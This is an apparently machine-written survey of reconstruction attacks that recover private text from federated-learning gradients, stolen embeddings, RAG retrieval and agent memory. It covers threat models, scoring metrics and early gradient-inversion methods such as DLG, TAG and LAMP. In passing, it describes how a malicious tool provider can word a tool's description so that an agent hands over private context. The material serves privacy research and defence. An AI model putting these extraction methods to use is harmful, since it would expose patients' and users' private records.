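# Reconstruction attacks on private text: recovering words from gradients, embeddings and retrieved memories

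## What is shared, who can see it, and what the attacker wants

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the words of a private text from something computed from it. For example, a hospital may want a language model that is good at reading clinical notes. It isn't allowed to send its notes to an outside company, and it has too few to train a good model alone, so it joins with other hospitals. Each hospital fine-tunes (further trains) a copy of the same model on its own notes and its own computers. It keeps the notes and sends a server only a gradient, a long list of numbers from which the server can work out how each of the model's parameters should change to fit the notes better. The server averages the hospitals' gradients and uses the result to update the shared model.

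Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, give medical records, financial reports and legal documents as examples of material that makes federated learning attractive. They also show that one participant can recover whole sentences of another's text from the averaged numbers. Search systems that store texts as vectors, and assistants that consult private records before answering, rely on a similar assumption that computed values are safe to share even when the text is not.

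### Tokens, gradients and one round of federated learning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) represents a client's batch of text at this stage as a matrix with one row per token and d columns, where d is the model's hidden dimension (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The model's layers then turn these rows into hidden states, with one vector of length d for each token position.

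Every row of that first matrix is a copy of a vocabulary entry, so an attacker who has the model also has a finite list of what each row could be and can test each entry. But searching by small adjustments is harder on text than on photographs, as Shrikanth and colleagues point out, because text is discrete. With a photograph, an attacker can start from random pixels and gradually adjust them towards the right ones. The same search on text can end at vectors that lie between vocabulary entries, and the attacker must still match each one to a real token.

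During training, the model predicts each next token, and a loss function measures how far off the prediction was. The gradient contains the slope of that loss for every parameter. A model with 160 million parameters therefore has a gradient of 160 million numbers, even if the hospital computed it from a single page.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with mobile phones in mind, since people type passwords and private messages on them. In one round, the server sends the current parameters to the participants, called clients. Each client computes a gradient on its own data and returns it. The server averages the gradients and takes one step:

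θ′ = θ − η · (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

Here θ stands for the old parameters, θ′ for the new ones, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), n for the number of clients, and G₁ to Gₙ for their gradients. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and three hospitals send gradient values of 4, −1 and 3 for that parameter. The average is 2, so the parameter moves to 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. McMahan and colleagues weighted the average by how much data each client holds, but Shrikanth and colleagues attack the version with the plain average, which is shown here.

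Federated learning has two common variants. In FedSGD, a client returns a single gradient per round. In FedAvg, it first takes several training steps on its own data and then returns the result, which saves communication. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) covers only FedSGD, which is easier to attack because a FedAvg update mixes gradients computed at different parameter values. Usage varies, however, and Shrikanth and colleagues call their plain average of raw gradients FedAvg.

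McMahan and colleagues defended the privacy of this approach by arguing that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. They added that the server can discard the update after use. But an update can stay within that limit and still contain all of a short text. They give an example of a leak in their first footnote. If a model represents text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a denser model would be harder to attack, though still vulnerable.

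### Vectors, retrieved documents and agent memories

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, whatever its length. An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so a computer can search by meaning. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested three models, which produce vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. Organisations keep such vectors in specialised databases, often run by another company. According to *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), these services present storage as safe because they receive only the vectors. This assumes, as Elaasar and Lopes describe it, that a vector keeps a text's meaning but not its wording. If that is wrong, an organisation that deletes its texts to comply with a data-minimisation policy but keeps the vectors may still be storing their wording.

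*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) formally defines embedding inversion. An encoder turns a text x into an embedding e, and the attacker looks for a function that turns e back into a text x̂ approximately equal to x. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that such a function can recover patients' full names from embedded clinical notes.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses these vectors to find stored text that can help a language model answer a question. *SoK*, a survey of 72 papers by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), divides the process into three stages. In indexing, the system cuts documents into chunks and stores an embedding of each. In retrieval, it embeds the user's question and finds the chunks whose vectors are closest. In generation, it adds those chunks to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an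 answer. Because the chunks are in plain text at this last stage, an attacker can recover them by getting the model to copy its input into its output, without inverting any embeddings.

Agent memory works in much the same way. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running code or calling outside services, known as tools. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) examines agents that store each past user query with the agent's solution as a record. When a new query arrives, the agent fetches the few most similar records and uses them as worked examples. These records can be as sensitive as any document. If a clinician asks about treatment for a patient, for example, the memory will contain that patient's condition. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this long-term memory, which lasts across conversations, from the short-term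 memory of the current conversation, which the agent clears when a new one begins.

### Where the attacker stands

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol and tries to learn private text from what it normally sees. A malicious attacker changes the model, the messages or the tools so that more text leaks. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, an honest-but-curious federated server sends out the model unmodified, while a malicious one may first alter its weights and biases. Both then see only the gradients that come back.

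The threat from a malicious server depends largely on whether clients check what it sends them. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that they trust the server and apply its parameters unchecked. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that tampering leaves anomalies, which clients can find by inspecting the model or the gradients, and that most deployed federated systems assume an honest-but-curious server. Attacks by an honest-but-curious server are weaker, but clients have no comparable way to detect them, because the server only computes on gradients it was due to receive.

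The table lists seven positions. The knowledge in the fourth column varies between attacks, so each row follows the assumptions of one named work.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it may change | What it must already know | Assumptions from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server that sees one client's update | That client's gradient | Nothing | The model and its vocabulary, which it has as the server | Kalikman and colleagues |
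| Server that alters the model | The gradients that clients compute on the altered model | The parameters it sends out, but not the architecture | The range of the input values | *No More Guessing* |
| Client that sees only the combined update | The shared model before and after the round, and its own gradient | Nothing | The tokenizer, the learning rate and the number of clients | Shrikanth and colleagues |
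| Client that alters its own update | The shared model in each round | The update it submits, and through it the next shared model | The model and the training protocol, which it has as a participant | Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt* |
| Holder of stolen vectors | Sentence embeddings without their texts | Nothing in the victim's system | Which embedding model produced them; it can query that model with texts of its own | Elaasar and Lopes |
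| Ordinary user of a RAG system | The answers to its own queries | The wording of those queries | Nothing about the database; it may know the language model, which is often public | *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) |
| Provider of a tool that an agent calls | Whatever the agent passes to the tool | The tool's behaviour and replies, even after release | Nothing about the model's parameters, the prompts or the stored memories | Gao and colleagues |

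A client that sees only the combined update can still work out the average gradient of the other clients. In the example above, the hospital that sent the value 4 sees the parameter move from 0.50 to 0.30. It divides the change by the learning rate to get the average of all three values, 2, and multiplies by three to get their sum, 6. Subtracting its own 4 leaves 2 for the other two hospitals, an average of 1. Repeating this for every parameter gives the average gradient of everyone else. With many clients, that average blends a great deal of text, but with only two clients it is exactly the other client's gradient. The method requires nothing beyond what every participant receives. An honest-but-curious server sees a similar blend under secure aggregation, a protocol that shows it only the sum of the updates.

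A malicious server can do more than its row in the table lists. Shi and colleagues, who sort attacks on gradients by the attacker's position, describe servers that insert extra components into the model or send different models to different clients, usually to make one person's data stand out from the batch. *No More Guessing* assumes an attacker who cannot change the architecture and has no sample of similar data, though several earlier attacks required such a sample.

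Clients that alter their own updates have drawn less attention as a threat to the privacy of other people's text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats altered updates mainly as sabotage, meant to lower the model's accuracy or plant a hidden trigger in it. An altered update is also merged into the model on which everyone else computes the next gradient, and Shi and colleagues include this kind of poisoning among the ways to isolate a victim's data. *SMTFL* (2025) likewise assumes that clients may try to reconstruct one another's data, whether or not they follow the protocol.

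It makes little difference where vectors are stolen from, and Elaasar and Lopes treat a database, a cache and the traffic between two services as equivalent sources. Their attacker has black-box access to the embedding model, so it can submit texts and receive vectors but cannot inspect the model's internals. Any customer of a commercial model has this access, which is enough to collect pairs of texts and vectors and train an inversion model on them.

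Users of an agent can attack its memory through their queries, much as users of a RAG system can attack its documents. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* considers one attacker who knows only what the agent is for and another who has also worked out how the agent measures similarity between queries. Both attackers need a memory that several users share. Gao and colleagues report that production systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, now tie each user's long-term memory to an identifier, so that one user's queries cannot retrieve another's records.

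That separation does not stop private data from leaking through tools. When a patient asks an agent to book a medical appointment, the agent may retrieve the patient's health conditions from memory and send them to the booking service as part of the request. This can happen even though the patient is the rightful user and the isolation works as designed. A malicious provider can also choose its replies so that the agent retrieves more records and passes them on. It can even influence the agent before the first call. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the provider words the tool's name and description so that the agent selects the tool and hands over private context as an input. However, such a provider cannot control when its tool is called. The owner of a weather tool has to wait for someone to ask about the weather, and common agent frameworks allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per query.

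### Which text comes back

Attacks on gradients recover training text, such as the notes on which the hospital fine-tuned its model. Attacks on embeddings and memories recover text that someone stored or sent while using a system, even if no model trained on it. This text can stay exposed for longer, because a vector database or an agent's long-term memory has to keep its records to be useful, whereas a server can discard a gradient after applying it. Private text can still leak if it is moved from the training data into a database. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that RAG systems leak their private documents, but also that adding retrieval reduces how much a model leaks of its training data.

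Researchers do not agree on what to call these attacks. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) classifies gradient inversion as a type of model inversion, a broad class in which an attacker reconstructs the input from a model's outputs, embeddings or gradients. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two because a gradient inversion attack starts from a training gradient, while a model inversion attack starts from a trained model.

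Three other privacy attacks are easy to confuse with reconstruction. Membership inference, as NIST defines it, determines whether a training set contained a particular record, which the attacker must already have. Attribute inference fills in one sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, for a record whose other features the attacker partly knows. In what Miranda and colleagues call training data extraction, the attacker prompts a finished model to complete a passage from its training data, without needing a gradient, vector or stored record. This works only on passages the model has memorised, whereas a gradient can expose a clinical note the first time the hospital trains on it.

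## How a reconstruction is scored against the true text

Researchers test reconstruction attacks on texts they already have, so they can compare each guess with the original. Different scores measure the recovery of words, runs of words, meaning or particular names, so the same guess can be perfect by one score and worthless by another.

### Scores that compare words

The strictest score is exact match, the share of texts recovered word for word. Exact match still requires a rule for which differences to ignore. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, ignore capitalization and strip whitespace before comparing.

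Most other scores start from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the guess's words that also occur in the true text. Recall is the share of the true text's words that also occur in the guess. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 applies this formula to tokens and ROUGE-1 applies it to words, so their scores are usually close. ROUGE-2 applies it to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Some papers report only the recall part of a ROUGE score, and many multiply the score by 100.

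BLEU, a metric from machine translation, computes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, and lowers the result if the guess is shorter than the original. If any of the four precisions is zero, the score is zero, unless the researchers smooth the counts or pool them over many texts.

Suppose the true text is "the cat chased the dog" and the guess is "the dog chased the cat". Both contain the same five words, so token F1 and ROUGE-1 are both 1.0. Three of the four pairs of adjacent words match ("the cat", "chased the" and "the dog"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the chased the", three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6. No run of three words matches, so BLEU is 0 without smoothing. Exact match is also 0.

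ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a readable text from a shuffled list of its words. In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) scored film reviews recovered from GPT-2 gradients before and after a step that puts the recovered tokens in order. ROUGE-1 was 91.2 out of 100 both times, while ROUGE-2 rose from 17.9 to 86.8 and ROUGE-L from 11.5 to 71.8.

Two less common scores also compare words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and lowers the score when the matching words are in a different order.

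### Scores that compare meaning or names

Embedding cosine is the cosine of the angle between the sentence embeddings of the guess and the original. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) computes it with the embedding model under attack. BERTScore uses a language model to compute a vector for each token based on its context, then measures how closely the tokens of one text match those of the other.

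Both scores can be high for a paraphrase. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed sentences from the vectors of five embedding models. The reconstructions scored 88% to 98% on embedding similarity but only 15% to 23% on BLEU.

Named-entity recall is the share of the original's names, places, dates or medical terms that reappear in the reconstruction. A separate model usually finds these entities. The score doesn't measure whether the surrounding words are correct, so a diagnosis counts as recovered even if the reconstruction has lost the "no" in front of it. The score also depends on where the researchers look for a match. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, compared recovered terms with a single list of 1,440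 terms from 100 discharge summaries, so a term could count as a match even if it came from another patient's report. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses a simpler test of whether any sensitive token appears in the reconstruction.

In the second example, the true text is "mrs keller was admitted on monday with severe chest pain", and the guess is the same except that it has "miller" instead of "keller". The table shows the scores for both examples.

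| Score | What it ignores | Cat and dog | Wrong surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | How close a failed guess came | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1, ROUGE-1 | Word order | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | Order beyond neighbouring pairs | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | Matching words that are out of order | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| BLEU (unsmoothed) | Missing words, except through the penalty for short guesses | 0 | 0.78 |
| Embedding cosine, BERTScore | Differences in wording that barely change the vectors | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
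| Named-entity recall | Everything outside the entities | No entities to recover | 0.67 for "keller", "monday" and "chest pain"; 0 for surnames alone |

The second guess gets nine of the ten words right but names the wrong patient. If the attack had instead recovered "keller" and got "severe" wrong, all three ROUGE scores would be the same, but the attack would have exposed the patient's identity.

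Entity scores can also understate a leak. One clinical note used by Meerza and colleagues mentions "baby olivero", which an older attack recovered as "baby oliver". Exact matching counts the surname as a miss, although anyone with a list of patients could probably correct it.

### Matching guesses to originals

When a client computes one gradient from a batch of sentences, an attack may return its guesses in any order, so researchers have to decide which guess to compare with which original. *NOIR* (2026), which proposes a private way to generate code with language models, gives each original the highest score that any guess gets against it. Under this rule, extra guesses can raise the result but never lower it.

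Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, work in the opposite direction. This systematisation, which proposes common definitions and tests ten attacks on images, matches each guess x to the nearest original f(x) and computes two numbers:

mean distance = (1/|R|) · Σ d(x, f(x)), summed over all x in R

coverage = |f(R)| / |T|

Each guess is matched to its nearest original under a chosen distance, and coverage is the fraction of originals matched at least once. Suppose a batch holds four clinical notes and an attack returns four near-perfect copies of the first. The mean distance between guesses and their matched originals is close to 0, which looks like success, but coverage is only 0.25.

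Their definition of a reconstruction algorithm also limits the number of guesses. The algorithm receives the target model and some stated extra knowledge, and must return exactly as many items as the target dataset contains. Without this limit, an attacker could output every possible combination of pixels, which would include every original but reveal nothing. The attacker may generate extra candidates but must choose among them without looking at the originals. Wen and colleagues object that existing attacks often break this rule by presenting the candidates that best match the target data.

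A reconstruction is exact under a given measure if its distance from the target dataset is zero, and approximate if the distance is at most some ε. An exact reconstruction can still differ from the true text if the measure ignores some differences. For example, ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so if distance is defined as 1 minus ROUGE-1, "the dog chased the cat" is an exact reconstruction of "the cat chased the dog".

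### How an attacker can check a guess

A real attacker doesn't have the true text, so it can't compute any of the scores above. But it can often repeat the computation that produced the shared value. With a stolen embedding, it embeds its guess and compares the result with the stolen vector. Elaasar and Lopes's attack does this after each revision and stops when the cosine similarity no longer improves. With a gradient, the attacker computes the gradient of its guess and measures the distance to the observed gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) warns that a close gradient only suggests, to some extent, that the tokens and their order are right.

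A close vector is also weak evidence that the wording is right. Tragoudaras and colleagues report high similarities alongside low BLEU scores. An attacker may therefore have a correct sentence but be unable to tell it from a nearly correct one. Published examples can hide this difficulty. Parampottupadam and colleagues mark the gaps in their reconstructed reports by aligning them with the originals, and they point out that a real attacker would not know where recovery had failed.

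### Where the scores mislead

*Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives pairs of reconstructions from noisy gradients that have equal ROUGE-L scores. In one pair, the sentence "who has seen my snorkel?" was reconstructed as "whokel scene has mynorkel?". The only whole word in common is "has", which gives a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/5 and a ROUGE-L of 0.222. The other sentence, "whether she will win is a question mary never considered", was reconstructed as a jumble that includes "mary", "win", "whether" and "question", and this also scores 0.222. A reader can easily guess the snorkel sentence from its fragments, but can hardly tell what the other one said about Mary.

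Another pair of reconstructions, both scoring 0.167, differ more in how much they recover. From "Pummel us with phony imagery or music", the attack recovered "imagery", "with" and recognisable pieces of "music", "pummel" and "phony". From "of softheaded metaphysical claptrap", it recovered only "of", followed by unrelated words. ROUGE-L gives "of" the same weight as a key noun and gives no credit for a broken word. Faustini and colleagues still consider it adequate for coarse comparisons, but they knew of no study that had tested whether differences in ROUGE-L agree with human judgements of reconstructed text.

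Token F1 can mislead in the same way. Tragoudaras and colleagues compared an attack that predicts an unordered set of words with one that writes whole sentences. On chat messages embedded with one popular model, their F1 scores were similar, at 50.2% and 52.8%, but the word-set attack recovered 0.02% of the named entities and the sentence attack recovered 26%. Common words such as "the" and "is" made up 53% of the test text, so an attack could get a respectable F1 score while recovering few informative words.

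Wen and colleagues found similar inconsistencies between image scores. On photographs of faces, two attacks did about equally badly on a score that compares whole collections of images (337 and 370, where lower is better), but got 0.023 and 0.346 on a score that compares individual images, where higher is better. The collection score also did not match GPT-4o's visual judgements. For one attack, the score improved as the target model's training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 photographs. But when asked which of six reconstructions looked most like the original, GPT-4o picked the one from the smallest training set 33.5% of the time and the one from the largest 5.3%.

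They also ran a short test on text, in which an attack on the embeddings of film reviews reached a semantic similarity of about 0.5 and a BLEU score of about 0.01. The similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated film reviews would be.

### Separating leakage from guessing

An attack model that has learned how people usually write can guess many words correctly without the vector or gradient. To measure leakage, researchers need to know how well the model would do by such guessing alone. Differential privacy can formally bound the attacker's advantage over this baseline, but most experiments compare the attack's score with the baseline's.

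Tragoudaras and colleagues re-examined the generative embedding inversion attack, which trains a language model to write out a sentence from its embedding. As part of that work, they tested whether embeddings reveal names from the embedding model's own training data. They took Wikipedia sentences on which the embedding models had trained and had another language model write two versions of each: one with the names and other entities replaced by blanks, and one with different names. They embedded only the blanked version. They then measured the probability that the attack model assigned to the original and to the version with different names, with and without that embedding.

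The table shows the results for one embedding model as mean log-likelihoods. Values closer to zero mean the attack model assigned the text a higher probability.

| Tokens measured | Embedding supplied? | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | No | −4.83 | −5.44 |
| Whole sentence | Yes | −5.15 | −5.61 |
| Replaced names only | No | −11.05 | −11.26 |
| Replaced names only | Yes | −10.40 | −13.33 |

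Over whole sentences, the attack model assigned the original a higher probability than the alternatives even without the embedding, so that difference is not evidence of a leak. On the names alone, it assigned the originals and the alternatives nearly equal probability until it received the embedding. Tragoudaras and colleagues describe the resulting gap as 28%, but this is a ratio of logarithms. If the logarithms are natural, the original names are about 19 times as probable per token as the alternatives.

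They conclude that the embeddings leak training data. The comparison does show that the embedding made the difference, but it is less certain that the information came from the training data. Most of the gap comes from the alternative names becoming less probable, while the original names became only slightly more probable. The embedding may just have helped the attack model reject names that fitted the rest of the sentence badly. Repeating the test with an embedding model that was not trained on these sentences would help to settle this.

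In a retrieval system, the equivalent check is to score ordinary answers when nobody is attacking. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies leaks planted in a RAG system's language model, counts an extraction as successful if its ROUGE-L against the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5. With no attack, 40% to 44% of code queries passed this threshold, compared with at most 1% of medical and email queries. An answer to a coding question may naturally repeat much of the retrieved code. A 50% success rate would therefore be strong evidence of an attack on medical records but weak evidence of one on code.

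To test whether attacks were guessing, Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some training images. A reconstruction that contains the square must have drawn on information about those images. Two attacks reproduced the square clearly. A weaker one never did, even when the researchers gave it sample images with the square. When they replaced the attacker's sample images with a similar but different collection, the stronger attacks got only moderately worse, which suggests that they did more than copy their samples.

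### Strict or partial scores

The main argument for exact match is that it is hard to achieve by luck on a long, unusual text and leaves no doubt about what the attacker has. A paraphrase may show that an attacker knows the subject of a text, but it does not show that the words leaked. Parampottupadam and colleagues left BERTScore out of their main results for this reason, though they report BLEU and ROUGE-L alongside exact match.

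Exact match becomes much harder as texts get longer. If an attack gets each token right with 99% probability, and errors are independent, it recovers a 32-token passage perfectly about 72% of the time but a 200-token passage only about 13% of the time. The longer passages would still be almost entirely readable. A single recovered diagnosis can also harm a patient, even if the rest of the clinical note is wrong.

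*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) argues for partial scores. It prefers F1 to BLEU on the grounds that word order usually matters less than the document's meaning. Word order can still matter, however. In a medical note, it may determine which of two relatives had the disease. For a set of emails from the energy company Enron, the paper also asks GPT-4 whether each reconstruction reveals sensitive information from the original, and reports the share of "yes" answers. This can detect a leak even when the wording differs, but the result depends on what GPT-4 classifies as sensitive.

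Researchers also need a threshold to turn partial scores into a success rate, and papers choose different ones. *NOIR* counts a prompt as recovered if it reaches a BLEU score of 20 out of 100 or a ROUGE score of 0.4. By default it compares single words, so a BLEU score of 20 requires only about one word in five to match, which common words alone might supply. A reconstruction with a ROUGE score of 0.45 would count as a success in *NOIR* but not in *RAGLeak*.

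Low scores need as much care as high ones when researchers use them to show that a defence works. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) measures resistance to reconstruction only with ROUGE-L and treats a lower value as better protection. By that standard, a defence that turned every private sentence into something like "whokel scene has mynorkel?" would look strong, even though a reader could still work out many of the original sentences.

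## First attacks on gradients, 2018–2022: from word lists to sentences

The earliest attack on text gradients recovered only a list of the client's words. Later attacks also tried to recover the words' order, at first from the gradient alone and then with a language model.

### Word lists from the embedding rows

A model that learns its token embeddings during training has a gradient row for every entry in its vocabulary. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, pointed out that most of these rows are zero, because only the embeddings of words in the client's batch can affect the loss. The non-zero rows therefore identify the client's words. McMahan and colleagues had described this leak in a footnote, but only for models that represent a text by which words occur in it.

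The row for a word w is a sum over the places where w occurs:

gradient row of w = Σ ∂L/∂eᵢ, summed over every position i that holds w

Here L is the loss and eᵢ is the input embedding at position i. If a word never occurs, its sum has no terms, so its row is zero.

Suppose a vocabulary has six words, each with an embedding of two numbers, and a hospital trains a classifier on the note "patient has fever no cough". The gradient of the embedding table might look like this:

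| Word | Gradient row | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| patient | (0.3, −0.1) | Yes |
| has | (−0.2, 0.4) | Yes |
| no | (−0.1, −0.6) | Yes |
| fever | (0.5, 0.2) | Yes |
| cough | (0.2, 0.1) | Yes |
| cancer | (0, 0) | No |

The server can read off the five words and tell that "cancer" does not occur, but it can't tell what order the words were in. The note "patient has cough no fever" would fill the same five rows, though it describes a different illness. The list doesn't show repetition either, because a word that occurs twice still has only one row. If the model is being trained to predict the next token, the list can also lack the last token of each text, because the model predicts that token but never takes it as input.

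Melis and colleagues used the word list to test whether a participant held a particular review, rather than to rebuild sentences. Their attacker was one of two participants training a small recurrent network to predict the star ratings of health-care reviews from Yelp. The attacker checked whether all of a review's words appeared in the list from a single batch of the other participant's data. The attacker never missed a review that was there, but got more false alarms as batches grew, because a long list contains the words of many reviews by chance. Precision fell from 0.92 with 32 reviews per batch to 0.62 with 512.

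They also used the unordered word lists to infer, almost perfectly, which kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about. Words such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" pointed to obstetricians, and "acne" and "mole" to dermatologists.

### When one matrix serves as input and output

The list becomes unclear if the model uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to predict output tokens. To predict the next token, a language model compares its hidden state h with a vector for each vocabulary entry and turns the results into probabilities. For one prediction, the gradient of the vector for token v is:

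(p(v) − 1) · h if v is the true next token, and p(v) · h otherwise

The probability p(v) is never exactly zero, so every output vector receives some gradient. Suppose the hospital trains a next-token model on the same note, and the model gives "cancer" a probability of 0.1 after "patient has". The output vector for "cancer" then receives a gradient of 0.1 · h, although the word is not in the note. This does not affect the input rows if the input and output matrices are separate. If the model uses one matrix for both, a design called tied embeddings, the input and output gradients are added in the same row. The row for "cancer" is then no longer zero, so it no longer shows that the word is absent.

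In 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues measured the difference between separate and tied embeddings. They recovered 866 of 921 tokens, with no false entries, from Pythia-160M, which has separate input and output embedding matrices. They recovered 875 of 906 tokens from GPT-2, which uses one matrix for both, but only by accepting the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients as candidates, so about four in five candidates were wrong.

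*AF-Muon* (2026), which proposes a training method for models with tied embeddings, independently supports this. It found that the output part dominates the combined gradient and that the input part points in an almost unrelated direction. The combined gradient therefore still contains information about the input words, but an attacker can't find it just by looking for zeros.

### Matching the gradient

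The word list uses only the fact that a row is non-zero. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used the values of the whole gradient. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of any guess, so it can search for a guess whose gradient equals the one it received. Their attack, known as DLG, solves:

(x\*, y\*) = the x′ and y′ that minimise ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

∇W is the client's gradient, and ∇W′ is the gradient the attacker computes from a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′. The attacker starts with random values for x′ and y′. At each step, it calculates how small changes to them would affect the distance between the two gradients, then adjusts them to reduce it. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

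For example, take a model with one parameter w, which multiplies its input x, and a loss of ½(wx − y)². The gradient for w is (wx − y) · x. If w is 1 and the label y is 0, the gradient is x². A client with the private input 2 sends a gradient of 4. The attacker knows the label and starts with the guess x′ = 1, which gives a gradient of 1 and a squared distance of 9 from the client's gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the next two guesses are 1.6 and 2.06, and the squared distance falls to 2.07 and then to 0.06.

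If the attacker had started at −1, the search would have ended near −2, which also gives a gradient of 4. Such coincidences are much rarer with a real gradient, because it has millions of values and a wrong guess would have to match all of them. But the search can still get stuck at a guess that no small change improves.

For text, x′ is a series of dummy embeddings, one for each token position. The attacker adjusts them as continuous values, then replaces each with the nearest entry in the model's embedding table. This rounding removes small errors, but if a dummy embedding ends up closest to the wrong entry, the attacker recovers the wrong word.

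Zhu and colleagues reconstructed text from the gradients of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They tried to recover three sentences from the web page of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In one of them, "annual conference" had appeared after 20 iterations, and the sentence was almost complete after 30. They attributed the remaining mismatches to ambiguity in how text splits into tokens.

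Zhu and colleagues gave only thin evidence about text. They showed three sentences, attacked one at a time, and gave no average score. The model also had random weights, whereas the hospitals in the earlier example would start from a trained model. On images, the attack worked for batches of up to eight. Larger batches are harder partly because N examples can be put in N! orders that all give the same gradient, and these pull the search in different directions. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by updating one example at a time.

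Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) reported in *iDLG* that DLG's search often failed to converge or to find the right label. They showed that an attacker can read the label directly from the gradient when the model trains with the usual classification loss. This works because, with a single example, the factor in front of h in the formula for output vectors above is negative only for the correct label. The attacker then has to search only for the input.

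### Why text was harder, and what TAG added

*TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave three reasons why text is harder to recover than images, besides the problem of vectors that fall between vocabulary entries. First, a position in a text has more possible tokens than a pixel has values. Second, the sensitive part of a text may be a few specific tokens, such as a name or a place, which the attacker must get exactly right. Third, a small error in a token number usually gives an unrelated word, whereas a small error in a pixel is hardly visible.

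They also found a weakness in DLG's distance. In trained models, and in some untrained ones, most gradient values are close to zero and a few are large. Squaring the differences lets the large ones dominate. If two values are off by 10 and 0.1, the first contributes 10,000 times as much to a squared distance, but only 100 times as much to a sum of absolute differences. TAG therefore adds a second term:

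distance = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₂ + α · ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₁

The first term is the straight-line distance, and the second is the sum of the absolute differences. The weight α is larger for layers closer to the input, whose gradients depend more directly on the text.

Deng and colleagues tested TAG on pre-trained BERT models of different sizes, using sentences from the linguistics literature (CoLA), film reviews (SST-2), and longer passages from news and Wikipedia (RTE). On average, TAG recovered 29% of tokens from the smallest model, 41% from the standard BERT and 50% from the largest. The 88.9% figure in their abstract comes from a single sentence in which the attack recovered eight of nine tokens.

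Few of the recovered tokens were next to the right neighbours. Average ROUGE-2 ranged from 0.03 on the smallest model to 0.15 on the largest. On a sample of 100 sentences, TAG still recovered about 1.5 times as many tokens as DLG and scored more than 2.5 times as high on ROUGE-2. On a compressed BERT with random weights, TAG recovered 34% of tokens from sentences of about ten words, but 23% from texts of about fifty.

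### LAMP: a second model to judge word order

Gradient matching often found the right words in the wrong order. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, explained that "weather is nice." and "nice weather is." can produce similar gradients, depending on how sensitive the model is to word position. A language model can easily distinguish the ordinary English sentence from the scrambled one, and LAMP uses GPT-2 for this. The model under attack is a BERT classifier.

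The attack alternates between two kinds of search. It first adjusts the dummy embeddings for 75 steps, as DLG and TAG do. It then tries 200 random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens, moving one token or a whole phrase, or moving the start of the sentence to the end. It keeps a rearrangement if this lowers the total:

gradient distance + λ · (average negative log-probability per token under GPT-2)

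The second part is low for fluent text, and λ sets its weight. The language model has little effect if λ is too low, while too high a value produces fluent text that has little to do with the gradient. The next round of adjustments then starts from the new order. LAMP also keeps the average length of the dummy embeddings close to that of real ones, because otherwise they tend to grow.

One test sentence was "i have six too many marbles." LAMP's reconstruction was "many marbles have six. too." after 500 steps and "have six. too many marbles." after 1,500. TAG's final reconstruction was "have six too manys, marble".

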